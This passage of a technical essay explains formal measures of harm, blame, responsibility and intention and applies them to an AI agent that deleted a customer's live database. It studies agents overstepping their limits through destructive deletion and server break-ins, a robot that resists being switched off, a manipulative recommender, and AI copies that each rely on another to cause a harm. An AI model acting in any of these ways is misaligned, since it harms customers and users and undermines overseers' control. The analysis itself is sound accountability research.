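A default utility can also hide a harm that somebody later repairs. Suppose a hacker takes money from a man's account and a colleague then gives him the same amount. If the default is the sum he started with, he has not fallen below it, so H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. Railway restored PocketOS's data after the deletion, and by the same reasoning the deletion would count as harmless if the outcome were only whether the company has its data today. The obvious remedy is to count the days without data as part of the outcome. Richens and colleagues instead measure the direct harm of the theft, which the later gift doesn't cancel.

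The accounts also differ on the amount of harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure how far the person's actual utility falls below the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower, and take the largest gap over all the alternatives. They find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, where Richens and colleagues found 0% and 10%. The 16% fits a comparison of treatment 1 with treatment 2, since 20% of patients die under treatment 1 and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those. The 20% is the share of patients whom treatment 2 kills.

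Richens and colleagues point out that a medicine is usually compared with no treatment. It seems odd to say that a drug harms people who would have died without it. But a patient's family might reasonably complain that the doctor chose the wrong drug, and then the relevant comparison is with the other treatment.

It is also not obvious how to add up harm across people. Beckers and colleagues describe two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Although the totals are equal, people would judge the policies very differently if one harmed only members of a poor minority and the other harmed people at random.

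### Who chooses the default?

Both accounts need a default, and neither gives a general rule for finding it. Richens and colleagues treat the default as part of the question. If a doctor's guidelines require treatment, treatment is the natural default, and she harms the patient by not giving it. A passer-by with no duty of care merely fails to help, because the natural default for him is no treatment. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with a customer who leaves no tip, which harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in much of Europe. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what people actually disagree about.

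Each side in a dispute can also choose the comparison that favours it. Beckers and colleagues imagine a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do but misses one patient's operable tumour, and she dies. Her family compares her death with what a human doctor would probably have achieved. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy available, so only outcomes possible under that policy should count.

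Measuring harm against a default action is risky, because an agent that takes the default action does no harm by definition. If the company running the database agent could name "delete when the disk is full" as the default, the deletion would not count as harm, whether or not there was a faulty script. Beckers and colleagues similarly object that a doctor who follows her guidelines and triggers a rare allergic reaction has harmed her patient, although following the guidelines looks like the default. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline and need not be the proper or expected action. In the doctor's case, someone asking about harm would naturally compare giving the drug with not giving it.

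That answer works only if the person choosing the baseline has no stake in the result. For AI systems, a duty that existed before the event, such as one set by a contract or regulation, would be a sensible source for the baseline. A customer who pays for storage can expect to have her records in the morning, and only a clear term in the contract would lower that baseline.

### Degree of blameworthiness

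Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame by looking at the situation before the action. Their measure starts with how much more likely the action a made the outcome φ than an alternative a′ would have:

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

They then reduce this number if the alternative was more costly. Let c(a) be the expected cost of an action, and let N be a number larger than the cost of any available action. The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ, relative to a′, is

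db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

The overall degree is the highest value over all the alternatives. It lies between 0 and 1.

The second factor deals with cases such as one in which Bob could save Tom's life only by giving up his own. Bob does nothing, and Tom dies. Tom's death was certain if Bob did nothing and impossible if Bob sacrificed himself, so δ = 1, yet few people would blame Bob. Suppose that doing nothing has a cost of 0 and dying has a cost of 100. With N = 101, the factor is 1/101, so Bob's blameworthiness is about 0.01. With N = 1,000, it is 0.9. Bob therefore gets a low score only if someone has chosen a low N, which gives costs more weight. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective and depends on the situation.

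Blameworthiness always concerns a particular outcome. In another of their examples, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of 0.2. An agent that does nothing has no blameworthiness for the five deaths. If pulling the lever requires no sacrifice, its blameworthiness for the sixth is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

For the deleted database, the alternative is to wait. Deleting takes 1 unit of effort and waiting takes none, so the cost factor is 1 and only the probabilities matter. If the agent assigned probability 0 to the script running, it expected to lose the records with probability 1 by deleting and 0 by waiting, so its degree of blameworthiness for the loss is 1. If it thought the script was 90% likely to run, the degree is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The deletion is an actual cause of the loss in both cases, because the agent's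 beliefs don't change the equations.

The company might object that waiting did have a cost, since the job would have failed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give effort, time, danger and emotional strain as examples of costs, but leave the list partly to the modeller. If we count the failed job as a cost of 10, the cost of waiting is 9 higher than that of deleting, and with N = 20 the factor falls to 11/20 = 0.55. But then an agent would deserve less blame the more it stood to gain from a harmful act. That seems wrong for ordinary gains, though it might be right if the job kept a hospital running.

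The formula can assign a group far more blame than it assigns to all the members combined. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who together empty a fishery. Each justifiably expects the others to overfish whatever he does, so each has a low degree of blameworthiness, and the degrees may add up to far less than 1. Treated as a single agent, the group has a degree close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest dividing the group's blame among its members according to Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, but leave the details open. The same gap would appear if hundreds of AI agents overloaded a server and each correctly predicted that the others would do so anyway.

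### Whose probabilities should count?

The probabilities so far have been the agent's own, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner warn against always using these. A man who drives after several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely. A doctor may believe that a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition because he never read its warning. In both cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the person should have had.

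The choice of standard makes a large difference for the PocketOS deletion. By its own account, the agent guessed that the call would affect only a test copy. If it thought the loss of live data very unlikely, its blameworthiness by its own probabilities is close to 0. If it could easily have checked what the call would delete, its blameworthiness by the probabilities it ought to have had is close to 1. The second standard is also easier to apply, because an investigator can find out what information was available to the agent but can't simply look up the probabilities that a language model assigned.

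But better information can also lower the figure. Suppose a log on the same machine showed that the faulty script was 90% likely to run, but the database agent never read the log. Using the probabilities the agent should have had, its blameworthiness is only 0.1, even though it believed that it alone would destroy the records. An agent should not be blamed less because of a fact it was too careless to discover. An investigator could avoid this by calculating blameworthiness with both the agent's actual probabilities and those it should have had, then using the higher figure so that neither negligence nor luck reduces the agent's blame.

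### Beckers on moral responsibility

If the agent was certain that the script would run, its blameworthiness is 0. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, argues that an account of responsibility should not excuse agents so easily. He treats responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for blame. He assumes that an AI system controls its actions whenever its program runs correctly. The system is then responsible for an outcome if it meets a causal condition and an epistemic condition about what it believed.

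The causal condition uses Beckers's variant of the NESS test. A path must lead from the action to the outcome, and each event on it must be a necessary element of a set that is sufficient for the next event. There must also be an alternative action that would not have caused the outcome along the same path or part of it.

Beckers prefers his definition to the Halpern-Pearl definition because of cases like the following. A gang leader orders the others to join him in shooting someone, and they obey. They all fire at once, and each shot is enough to kill. Under the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, the leader is the only cause, because nobody would have fired without him, but the victim would still have died if any one of the others had not fired. The followers are not even part of a cause, because the leader alone is a cause and the definition doesn't allow a cause to contain a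 smaller one. Beckers's definition counts every follower as a cause. An AI agent might similarly direct several others and take part in the task itself, and a definition that automatically cleared the others would be a poor basis for assigning responsibility.

For the epistemic condition, there must be an alternative action for which one of the following holds, according to the agent's beliefs:

1. The alternative would have made the outcome less likely.
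2. The alternative would have left the outcome equally likely, but would have made the agent less likely to cause it.

The first clause is the idea behind the degree of blameworthiness, without the costs. The second covers cases such as a firing squad of ten, where each member knows that he cannot lower the probability of the prisoner's death. Nobody would be responsible under the first clause alone, but each member is responsible under the second because he could have refused to be a cause of the death.

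Beckers gives priority to the first clause because an agent can reduce its chance of causing an outcome while making the outcome more likely. In his example, a bomb explodes if either of two switches is on, and an assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will turn on switch 1. The assassin turns on switch 2, which raises the probability of an explosion from 60% to 100%. But one of the detonators works only if switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off, so leaving switch 2 off can also count as a cause. By the assassin's estimate, turning it on has a 40% chance of causing the explosion, compared with 60% for leaving it off. His choice would therefore satisfy a rule that only required agents to minimize their chance of causing the outcome.

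Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, different from Chockler and Halpern's. It is the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times the increase in the probability of causing it, where α is a weight. For the database agent, deleting is certain to cause the loss and waiting never causes it, so the second term is always α.

| Agent's probability that the script runs | Degree of blameworthiness | Beckers's degree of responsibility |
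|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 + α |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 + α |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 + α |
| 1 | 0 | α |

Some evidence suggests that people judge similarly. Beckers cites a 2021 study by Kirfel and Lagnado of cases in which either of two acts is enough for the outcome. Participants held an agent more responsible when it acted typically. This fits the measure, because the other agent's act is then surprising, and an agent that doesn't expect it believes that the outcome depends on its own act. The finding supports the part of the measure that concerns the probability of the outcome, but not any particular value of α.

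### Frankfurt's case

Harry Frankfurt described cases in which a person acts on his own initiative, but a hidden backup would have forced him to do the same thing otherwise. They are meant to show that someone can be responsible for what happened without having been able to avoid it. Beckers uses a version from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner that concerns an outcome, Smith's death. Jones poisons Smith, who dies. Jones does not know that Black was watching and would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith if he had held back.

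Let JP = 1 mean that Jones poisons Smith, BM = 1 that Black manipulates Jones, JS = 1 that Jones shoots, and SD = 1 that Smith dies. The equations are

- BM = 1 − JP
- JS = BM
- SD = max(JP, JS)

This example has the structure of the deleted database, with one more step in the backup. The poisoning is therefore not a but-for cause of the death, but it is an actual cause, because the death depends on the poisoning when BM is held at 0. It is also a cause under Beckers's definition.

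Jones knows nothing about Black, so he believes that Smith will live unless Jones poisons him. Given the probabilities Jones assigns, his degree of blameworthiness is 1 if holding back was no more burdensome than poisoning Smith. Beckers's first clause also holds, so both accounts give the answer most people would. The case stops looking puzzling once we use separate tests for what caused the death and what Jones thought he could avoid.

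The two accounts give different results if Jones knows about Black and is certain that Black will succeed. Poisoning Smith then makes no difference to the probability of Smith's death, so Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0. On Beckers's account, Jones is still responsible under the second clause, because he could have left the killing to Black's scheme.

AI systems could easily face this version. Suppose an agent receives a harmful request and is sure that, if it refuses, the operator will pass the task to another model that will comply. Under the degree of blameworthiness, the agent would be excused for complying, and so would every other model that reasoned the same way. Beckers's second clause avoids this, and it never requires an agent to make the outcome in question more likely. But under that clause, an agent can be responsible for doing the kinder thing. The sniper who kills a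 captive to spare him from torture is responsible for his death, since he would have died anyway and she chose to be the cause. Beckers would need a further account of harm and blame to excuse her, and he leaves blame for later work.

Neither measure depends on what the agent was trying to achieve. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and a bystander diverts it onto a track where it kills one, the bystander's degree of blameworthiness for that death can be 1, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. It would be the same if she had diverted the trolley because she wanted the victim dead.

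## How can intention be defined by what an agent would have done otherwise?

The deletion at 02:00 freed disk space, let the job finish and destroyed the customer's records. It was an actual cause of all three outcomes, and in the agent's diagram each follows from the deletion with certainty. Causation and foresight therefore can't distinguish the finished job, which gave the agent 10 units of utility, from the lost records, which gave it nothing. An agent that deleted the database out of spite would have caused and foreseen the same things. To tell the two agents apart, we need to know which outcomes gave each a reason to act.

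### The counterfactual test

One way to find an agent's reasons, called the counterfactual test of intention, is to imagine that an outcome would have happened whatever the agent did. If the agent would then have had no reason to act as it did, it intended the outcome. Otherwise, the outcome was a side effect.

The test comes from a cognitive science paper, *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015), which used influence diagrams to model how people infer one another's intentions. The test starts with the agent's best policy and the best outcome the agent can foresee from it, defined as the one with the highest product of utility and probability. Some nodes are then removed from the diagram, and the best policy is calculated again. If the policy changes, the agent intended the foreseen values of those nodes, provided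 that removing only some of them would not have changed the policy.

A bystander diverts a trolley from five people towards one. She would still divert it if the model had no nodes for the one person, but she would leave the switch alone if it had no nodes for the five, because throwing it takes a little effort. So she intends to save the five, and the one person's death is a side effect.

This version removes an outcome from the diagram instead of guaranteeing it. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds "removal" a little ambiguous and instead forbids a node from taking its foreseen value. In the database example, if the disk space could not become free, deleting would yield −1 and waiting 0, so the agent would wait. If the records could not be lost, deleting would still yield 9, so the agent would still delete. Forbidding an outcome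 differs from guaranteeing it, but both stop the deletion from affecting that outcome, and in this example both tests identify the free space as intended and the loss of records as a side effect.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues apply their test to whole plans. In one of their trolley cases, throwing a switch saves one person but sends the trolley towards five others. Throwing a second switch then diverts it onto an empty track. Someone who throws the first switch intends to throw the second. If we judged only her first action, she would seem to be killing five people to save one. Similarly, an agent might delete a database as the first step in rebuilding it from a backup, and an investigator would have to consider both steps.

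The paper also reports an experiment in which 100 participants read stories about Hank, who throws a switch. The researchers varied who was on each track: one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. In all 11 versions, participants were more likely to think that Hank acted to save the people on the main track than to kill those on the side track. They inferred an intention to kill most often when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he killed his brother. A model with five adjustable parameters, representing an observer who infers Hank's wishes from his choice, fitted the answers closely (R = 0.97). But every story had the same layout of tracks, so the experiment did not vary whether a death was a means or a side effect. The results show that people use an action's harms and benefits to infer intentions, but they give weaker support to the counterfactual test itself.

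### Intending an action

In 2018, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reformulated the test using structural causal models, with separate definitions for intending an action, intending to affect a variable and intending to bring about a particular value of that variable. All three definitions use the agent's epistemic state, meaning its utility function and the probabilities it assigned before acting.

An agent intended an action if three conditions hold:

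- The agent performed the action.
- It had at least one alternative.
- By its own probabilities and utilities, the action had at least as high an expected utility as every alternative.

The database agent intended to delete, since deleting yields 9 and waiting yields 0. The second condition excludes events such as an epileptic seizure from counting as intended. It also applies to a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a climber realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that he had no alternative at that moment, so he did not intend to let go, even if he would otherwise have chosen to. If someone acts at gunpoint, whether he intended the act depends on whether the modeller counts refusing as an option.

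The third condition is demanding. Suppose the agent checks the disk, finds plenty of space and deletes the database anyway. It gets 9 when it could have had 10, so the deletion counts as unintended, although nobody would call it an accident. People often act against their own interests on purpose, and a language model may not maximise any stable utility function. Ashton likewise calls it a strong assumption that the actor maximises a known utility.

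### Intending to affect a variable

The definition of intending to affect a variable contains the counterfactual test, which compares the action a with the alternatives in a reference set R that excludes a. EU(a) is the expected utility of a, and EU(a′; O′ as under a) is the expected utility of an alternative a′ if, in every context, the variables in O′ took the values that a would have given them.

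By doing a, an agent intends to affect a set of variables O if there is a set O′ that contains O and meets two conditions:

1. For some a′ in R, EU(a) ≤ EU(a′; O′ as under a).
2. No smaller set contained in O′, including the empty set, meets condition 1.

Condition 1 requires that some alternative be at least as good as the action once the variables in O′ are fixed. Condition 2 requires O′ to be minimal, so it contains nothing the agent was indifferent to.

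For the database agent, the reference set contains only waiting. We leave out the faulty script because the agent does not know about it. As before, deleting yields 9 and waiting with nothing guaranteed yields 0.

- **Free space:** If the agent waits but F = 1 anyway, the job finishes and the agent saves the effort of deleting, so waiting yields 10. Since 10 is at least 9, the agent intended to affect the free space.
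- **The finished job:** If the agent waits but J = 1 anyway, waiting again yields 10, so the agent intended to affect this too.
- **The lost records:** If the agent waits but L = 1 anyway, the job still fails and waiting yields 0. Since 0 is less than 9, the loss gave the agent no reason to delete.

If both the free space and the loss were guaranteed, waiting would yield 10, so this pair meets condition 1. But the free space is enough by itself, so the pair is not minimal. Without condition 2, every side effect would count as intended, because we could always add it to a set that already contained the agent's real aim.

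The calculation requires a utility for a night on which the agent waits and the space is free anyway. Ashton objects that such combinations sometimes make no intuitive sense. He considers a man who bombs his own plane to collect the insurance, and asks whether the man should receive the utility of a payout in a world where the plane never exploded. In the database example, the combination is easy to imagine because an engineer could plug in a second disk. When nobody can describe how an outcome might have happened without the action, the utility assigned to that combination is little more than a guess.

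### Why the definition uses supersets

Suppose the agent also gains 5 units of utility if the customer loses the records, perhaps because its designers reward it for removing a competitor's data. Its utility is now

U = 10J + 5L − A

and deleting yields 10 + 5 − 1 = 14.

| Guaranteed if the agent waits | Waiting, if the loss is worth 0 (deleting yields 9) | Waiting, if the loss is worth 5 (deleting yields 14) |
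|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Free space | 10 | 10 |
| The loss | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 15 |

If the free space were guaranteed, the agent would still delete the database to cause the loss, and if the loss were guaranteed, it would still delete it to free the space. A test that considered one outcome at a time would therefore reach the absurd conclusion that the agent intended neither. Ashton describes the same problem for a plane owner with two insurance policies, either of which would make bombing the plane worthwhile.

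The superset O′ solves this because it lets us guarantee F as well when showing that the agent intended to affect L. Waiting then yields 15, which is at least 14. Neither guarantee is enough alone, so the pair is minimal and the agent intended to affect both variables.

An agent can also welcome an outcome without intending it. If the loss were worth only 0.5 to the agent, deleting would yield 9.5, while waiting with the space guaranteed would yield 10. The agent would then wait, so only the space (and the job it allows) would count as intended. In this example, the loss becomes intended once it is worth more than 1, the effort of deleting. That seems reasonable, but a small change in the assumed effort can change the verdict.

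The minimality condition can exclude outcomes that an agent does intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who credit the example to Beckers, describe a student who studies for an exam. Good grades and the job they lead to are each worth 10 to her, and studying lowers her utility by 1, so studying yields 19. If the grades were guaranteed, she would get the job too, so not studying would yield 20 and she would not study. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would yield 10, so she would still study. The grades alone are therefore a minimal set, and the definition implies that she did not intend to get the job.

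The proposed remedy is to add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades give her. Guaranteeing both the accomplishment and the job then yields 20, and guaranteeing only one is not enough, so she intends both. This gives the right answer, but the modeller has to notice the problem first. In an investigation, a safer rule would be to give each thing the agent values its own variable, separate from the means of achieving it.

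Finding a minimal superset can also take a long time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which would probably make it harder than any problem in NP. They expect it to be manageable in practice because usually only a few outcomes affect an agent's utility.

### Choosing the reference set

The database agent had only one alternative, but when an agent has several, the verdict can depend on which of them the reference set contains. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Daniel, a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally, at 1 unit each. Program 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and program 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each program has an overhead of 1. Daniel chooses program 1, which yields 5 + 4 − 1 = 8.

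| Guaranteed | Program 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, guaranteeing the schools is enough, because Daniel would then do better with program 2. Guaranteeing the clinics is not enough, so it follows that he intended to support only the schools, even though he cares about the clinics just as much. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, both guarantees are necessary to reach 8, so it follows that he intended to support both.

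Comparing an action only with doing nothing can miss a motive, although that comparison is often natural. In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent can save either George or both Tom and Jim, but saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10 and his shoes at 10.5, and subtracts 1 for the effort of any rescue. Saving George yields 9 and saving the other two yields 8.5, so he saves George. If the only alternative considered is doing nothing, he counts as intending only to save George, since his shoes would have been safe either way. To show that he also intended to protect his shoes, the reference set must include saving Tom and Jim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore suggest that the set include what society regards as the moral choice, along with the default.

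The same issue arises if the database agent could have moved the records to another disk. Suppose moving them also frees the space but takes 3 units of effort, so it yields 7. We also add a variable for effort.

- Compared with waiting, the agent deleted the records to free space.
- Compared with moving the records, it deleted them to save effort. Both actions free the space, so guaranteeing the space leaves moving at 7. If moving took only 1 unit of effort, it would yield 9, as much as deleting.

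Both answers are correct because "why did it delete the records?" and "why did it delete them instead of moving them?" are different questions. The loss is not intended in either comparison, but only the second comparison shows that the agent destroyed a customer's data to avoid a small inconvenience, which matters for judging how badly it behaved. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right reference set, so an investigator should report which alternatives were compared and include any harmless one that was available.

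### What the agent believed

These definitions use the agent's own utilities and probabilities. This explains the verdict on Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian he ran over was the uncle he wanted to kill. Suppose his uncle's death is worth 100 to him and a stranger's death −100, and he thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the pedestrian is his uncle. The expected utility of hitting the pedestrian is then about −99.8, compared with 0 for avoiding him. Hitting him was not an intended action, so Louis did not intend the death it caused.

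Beliefs can also matter when the agent acts deliberately. Suppose the agent that gains 5 from the loss knows about the faulty script and believes it will run with probability p. If the agent waits with the space guaranteed, it expects 10 + 5p, because the script may destroy the records anyway, while deleting still yields 14. When p is at least 0.8, waiting is at least as good as deleting, so the free space is a sufficient reason for the deletion and the agent did not intend the loss. When p is lower, the agent intended both the free space and the loss.

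Two agents with the same wishes can therefore perform the same deletion while only one of them intends the loss. The agent that expected the script to run did not delete the records in order to lose them, even though it was glad they were gone, because the small increase in the chance of losing them was not worth the effort.

### Intending a particular outcome

A doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer, because removing part of the lung is the only hope of saving him. The operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but she certainly didn't intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition for particular values. By doing a, an agent intends to bring about O = o if

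1. it intends to affect O by doing a,
2. it considers O = o a possible result of a, and
3. of all the values of O that it considers possible under a, o has the highest expected utility.

Suppose an operation succeeds 30% of the time, and the doctor assigns a utility of 100 to a cure and 0 to a death. Operating also lowers her utility by 1, so its expected utility is 30 − 1 = 29. Without the operation the patient is sure to die, so not operating yields 0. To test whether she intends to affect his survival, we imagine that she doesn't operate but he survives exactly when the operation would have saved him. That yields 30, which is more than the 29 she gets from operating, so she intends to affect his survival. She prefers a cure to a death, so she intends to cure him and does not intend his death.

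An agent can intend an outcome that doesn't occur. The doctor intended a cure even though her patient died, and an agent whose attack on a server fails may still have intended to break in. Ashton notes that this fits laws that punish attempts. The second condition also means that an agent didn't intend harm it caused by an honest mistake. If the PocketOS agent was certain that its call would reach only a test copy, it didn't intend to destroy the live data, whatever its utilities were.

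Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the definition fits ordinary language less well when success is unlikely. Someone who buys a lottery ticket with a top prize of $5 million satisfies all three conditions for intending to win it, but we would normally say that he hopes to win, not that he intends to. They would also say that a doctor hopes to cure a patient if the chance of success is only 30%.

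The law has reasons to ignore this difference. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) discusses an assassin who shoots from so far away that he expects to miss. If he hits his target, he should still count as having intended it, because otherwise people could attempt unlikely crimes with impunity. The same applies to an AI agent that tries thousands of passwords, each with a tiny chance of working. A low chance of success is a poor reason to deny that an agent intended a harm, even if "hopes" sounds more natural than "intends".

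The requirement that the outcome be the best possible is harder to defend. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out, the buyer of the lottery ticket might be happy with any prize over $10,000. Suppose an agent breaks into a server to copy as many of its 1,000 customer files as it can, and gets 300. If the variable is the number of files copied, then under this definition the agent intended to copy 1,000 and did not intend to copy 300. A lawyer could use this to argue that the actual theft was unintended. An investigator could avoid the problem by asking whether the agent intended to copy any files.

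Ashton observes that a football spectator can't intend a result unless she believes she can affect it. Ward and colleagues show that, under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent can intend to bring about an outcome without this belief. In their example, a recommender system picks videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, which gives the system a high reward whatever it has picked.

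Suppose the user watches for 1 hour if the video is appealing and 0 hours if it is dull, but the app runs for 8 hours if the user falls asleep. The system intends to affect the viewing time by picking an appealing video, since the video matters whenever the user stays awake. But the best possible viewing time is 8 hours, so the definition implies that the system intends to bring about 8 hours of viewing, which it can't influence, and does not intend to bring about the 1 hour that was its reason for picking the video.

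The definition of intending to affect a variable doesn't have this fault. If the agent has no influence over a variable, guaranteeing its value changes nothing, so the variable never belongs to a minimal set. A modeller could therefore fix the example by using separate variables for the hours the user spends awake and asleep. Ward and colleagues instead change the faulty definition so that an outcome is guaranteed only in the contexts where it gave the agent a reason to act.

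## What does an influence diagram show about an agent's intentions?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that a recommender system intended the viewing time it gained when its user fell asleep, even though it could not influence that outcome. Ward and colleagues avoid this by assessing intention separately in each context. Their work also yields a rule, based on the arrows in an influence diagram, that can sometimes show that an agent did not intend a harm even if nobody knows its exact utilities.

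### Intentionally causing an outcome in a context

Suppose an agent follows policy π, and R is the reference set of policies it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes the value that O takes in context e if there is a set of variables Y that contains O, and a set of contexts for each variable in Y, such that:

1. Context e is one of the contexts chosen for O.
2. For some policy π̂ in R, EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂; Y as under π in the chosen contexts).
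3. No smaller Y, and no smaller set of contexts for any variable in Y, satisfies condition 2.

The inequality works as in the earlier definition, except that the variables in Y are guaranteed only in the chosen contexts and follow their own equations in all others. The diagram, probabilities and utilities are still the agent's own.

Like the earlier definition, condition 3 excludes side effects by keeping Y small. It also adds a requirement that the sets of contexts be small, which excludes outcomes that the agent got by luck.

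In Ward and colleagues' recommender example, the system knows whether a user wants comedy or drama, and it can show either genre or something addictive. The user watches only the preferred genre or something addictive. To include the sleeping user, suppose the user wants comedy with probability 0.4, wants drama with probability 0.4 and is asleep with probability 0.2. An awake user watches for 1 hour or not at all. If the user is asleep, the app runs for 8 hours. The system's utility is the number of hours.

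Always showing addictive content yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4. The table compares this with two worse policies.

| Contexts in which the viewing time is guaranteed | Always show comedy | Show the genre the user doesn't want |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| The user is asleep | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| The user wants comedy | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The user wants drama | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| The user wants either genre | 2.4 | 2.4 |

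The system shows addictive content to make drama lovers watch when the alternative is always showing comedy, and to make both kinds of user watch when the alternative is showing the wrong genre. Guaranteeing the sleeping user's 8 hours makes no difference in either comparison, so no minimal set includes that context. The system therefore intentionally causes the 1 hour but not the 8, which is the correct result.

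A third alternative is to show each user the genre they want. This also yields 2.4 with nothing guaranteed, so the system had no reason to show addictive content rather than follow this policy. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, excludes such comparisons by requiring the alternative to do worse than the policy followed, a condition he regards as implicit in the original. But someone worried about manipulation may want to know why the system chose addictive videos over the user's favourites. In this model, it was indifferent between them. If addictive videos held users even slightly longer, the extra viewing would be its reason for choosing them.

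The minimal sets of contexts can also exclude too much. Suppose an agent breaks into a server that is equally likely to hold passwords, worth 10 to the agent, or gift codes, worth 1. Breaking in costs 1, so its expected utility is 5 + 0.5 − 1 = 4.5. If the agent stayed out but still got the passwords whenever the server held them, its expected utility would be 5. The chance of passwords was therefore enough reason to break in, so if the server turns out to hold gift codes, the definition implies that the agent did not intentionally take them. This is hard to accept, because the agent broke in to take whatever was there. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent that intends to affect a variable, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, intentionally causes its value in at least one context. That context may not be the one that occurred, so an investigator should ask both whether the agent intended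 to affect the variable and whether it intentionally caused the actual outcome.

The definition works well for the means to a goal. In another example from the paper, a robot fetching coffee must get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off. If one of these steps were guaranteed, the robot could skip it, so by the definition it intentionally causes each of them. The robot can therefore intend to stay on without having been given a desire to do so.

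### From intention to actual cause

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own diagram. The proof uses the context e and the alternative policy π̂ from condition 2. If π̂ would have led to the same outcome in e, guaranteeing the outcome there would change nothing, so we could drop e from the set of contexts. Condition 3 forbids this because it requires the set to be minimal. The outcome in e would therefore have been different under π̂.

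This argument holds no variables fixed, so it shows that the decision is a but-for cause, which is more than the theorem requires. The decision only has to be a cause in the agent's diagram, so an agent that doesn't know about the faulty script can intentionally cause the loss of the records, even though the script would have deleted them anyway.

The converse is false, since an action can be an actual cause of an outcome the agent did not intend. In the original story, the deletion is an actual cause of the loss in both the agent's diagram and the diagram of the world, but the loss gave the agent no reason to delete. Carey describes the theorem as showing that intention and actual cause are equivalent, but it shows only that intention implies actual cause.

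### When the agent knows the harm will happen anyway

Ward and colleagues draw a corollary from the theorem: if an outcome would be the same whatever the agent did, the agent does not intentionally cause it. This matters when an agent knows about a backup. (A hidden backup, as in Frankfurt's case, has no place in the agent's diagram and so makes no difference.)

The agent described earlier gains 5 if the records are lost. If it is certain that the script will run, it does not intend the loss, because if the space were guaranteed, waiting would yield 15 and deleting only 14. However, it still values the loss, and its deletion is an actual cause of the loss.

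One argument for this verdict is that the agent didn't need to delete anything to get what it wanted from the loss. With no job to finish, waiting would yield 5 and deleting only 4, so it would have left the script to delete the records. Ward and colleagues give a supporting example in which a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine happens to choose the fatal direction, the spy gets the result he wanted without intentionally causing it.

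The verdict is less convincing when several agents act as one another's backups. In the firing squad of ten, each soldier is certain that the prisoner will die whether or not he shoots. The corollary implies that no soldier intends the death, even though the squad's purpose is to kill the prisoner. If copies of an AI agent all gain from the loss of the records, and each is sure that another copy will delete them, then by the same corollary each could delete them without intending the loss.

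A defender of the definition can reply that each soldier's reason for firing is to obey the order, and that the intention to kill belongs to the squad. If we model the squad as one agent with one decision, guaranteeing the prisoner's death removes the squad's reason to fire, so the squad intends the death. This works well for copies of one AI model, which could reasonably share a decision node, but less well for unrelated agents that never agreed on anything.

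The model can also leave out part of what an agent values. Someone seeking revenge may want to destroy the records himself, so having a backup destroy them would not satisfy him. Adding a variable for "the agent destroyed the records" to the model would capture his intention.

The definition seems right about the narrow question of why the agent deleted the records instead of waiting. But the answer shouldn't excuse the agent, which avoids intending the loss only by relying on someone else's fault. An investigator could also repeat the test with the script removed from the diagram. Without the script, waiting with the space guaranteed yields only 10, so the agent would have deleted the records partly to cause the loss. This result shows what the agent was prepared to do, though it doesn't change what the agent intended that night.

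The corollary also has an exception that the proof does not cover. Suppose there is no job to finish, and the agent gains 5 if the records are lost but loses 3 if the script runs, because the script slows its machine. Deleting yields 5 − 1 = 4.

| Guaranteed if the agent waits | Utility of waiting |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| The script stays inactive | 0 |
| The loss | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Both | 5 |

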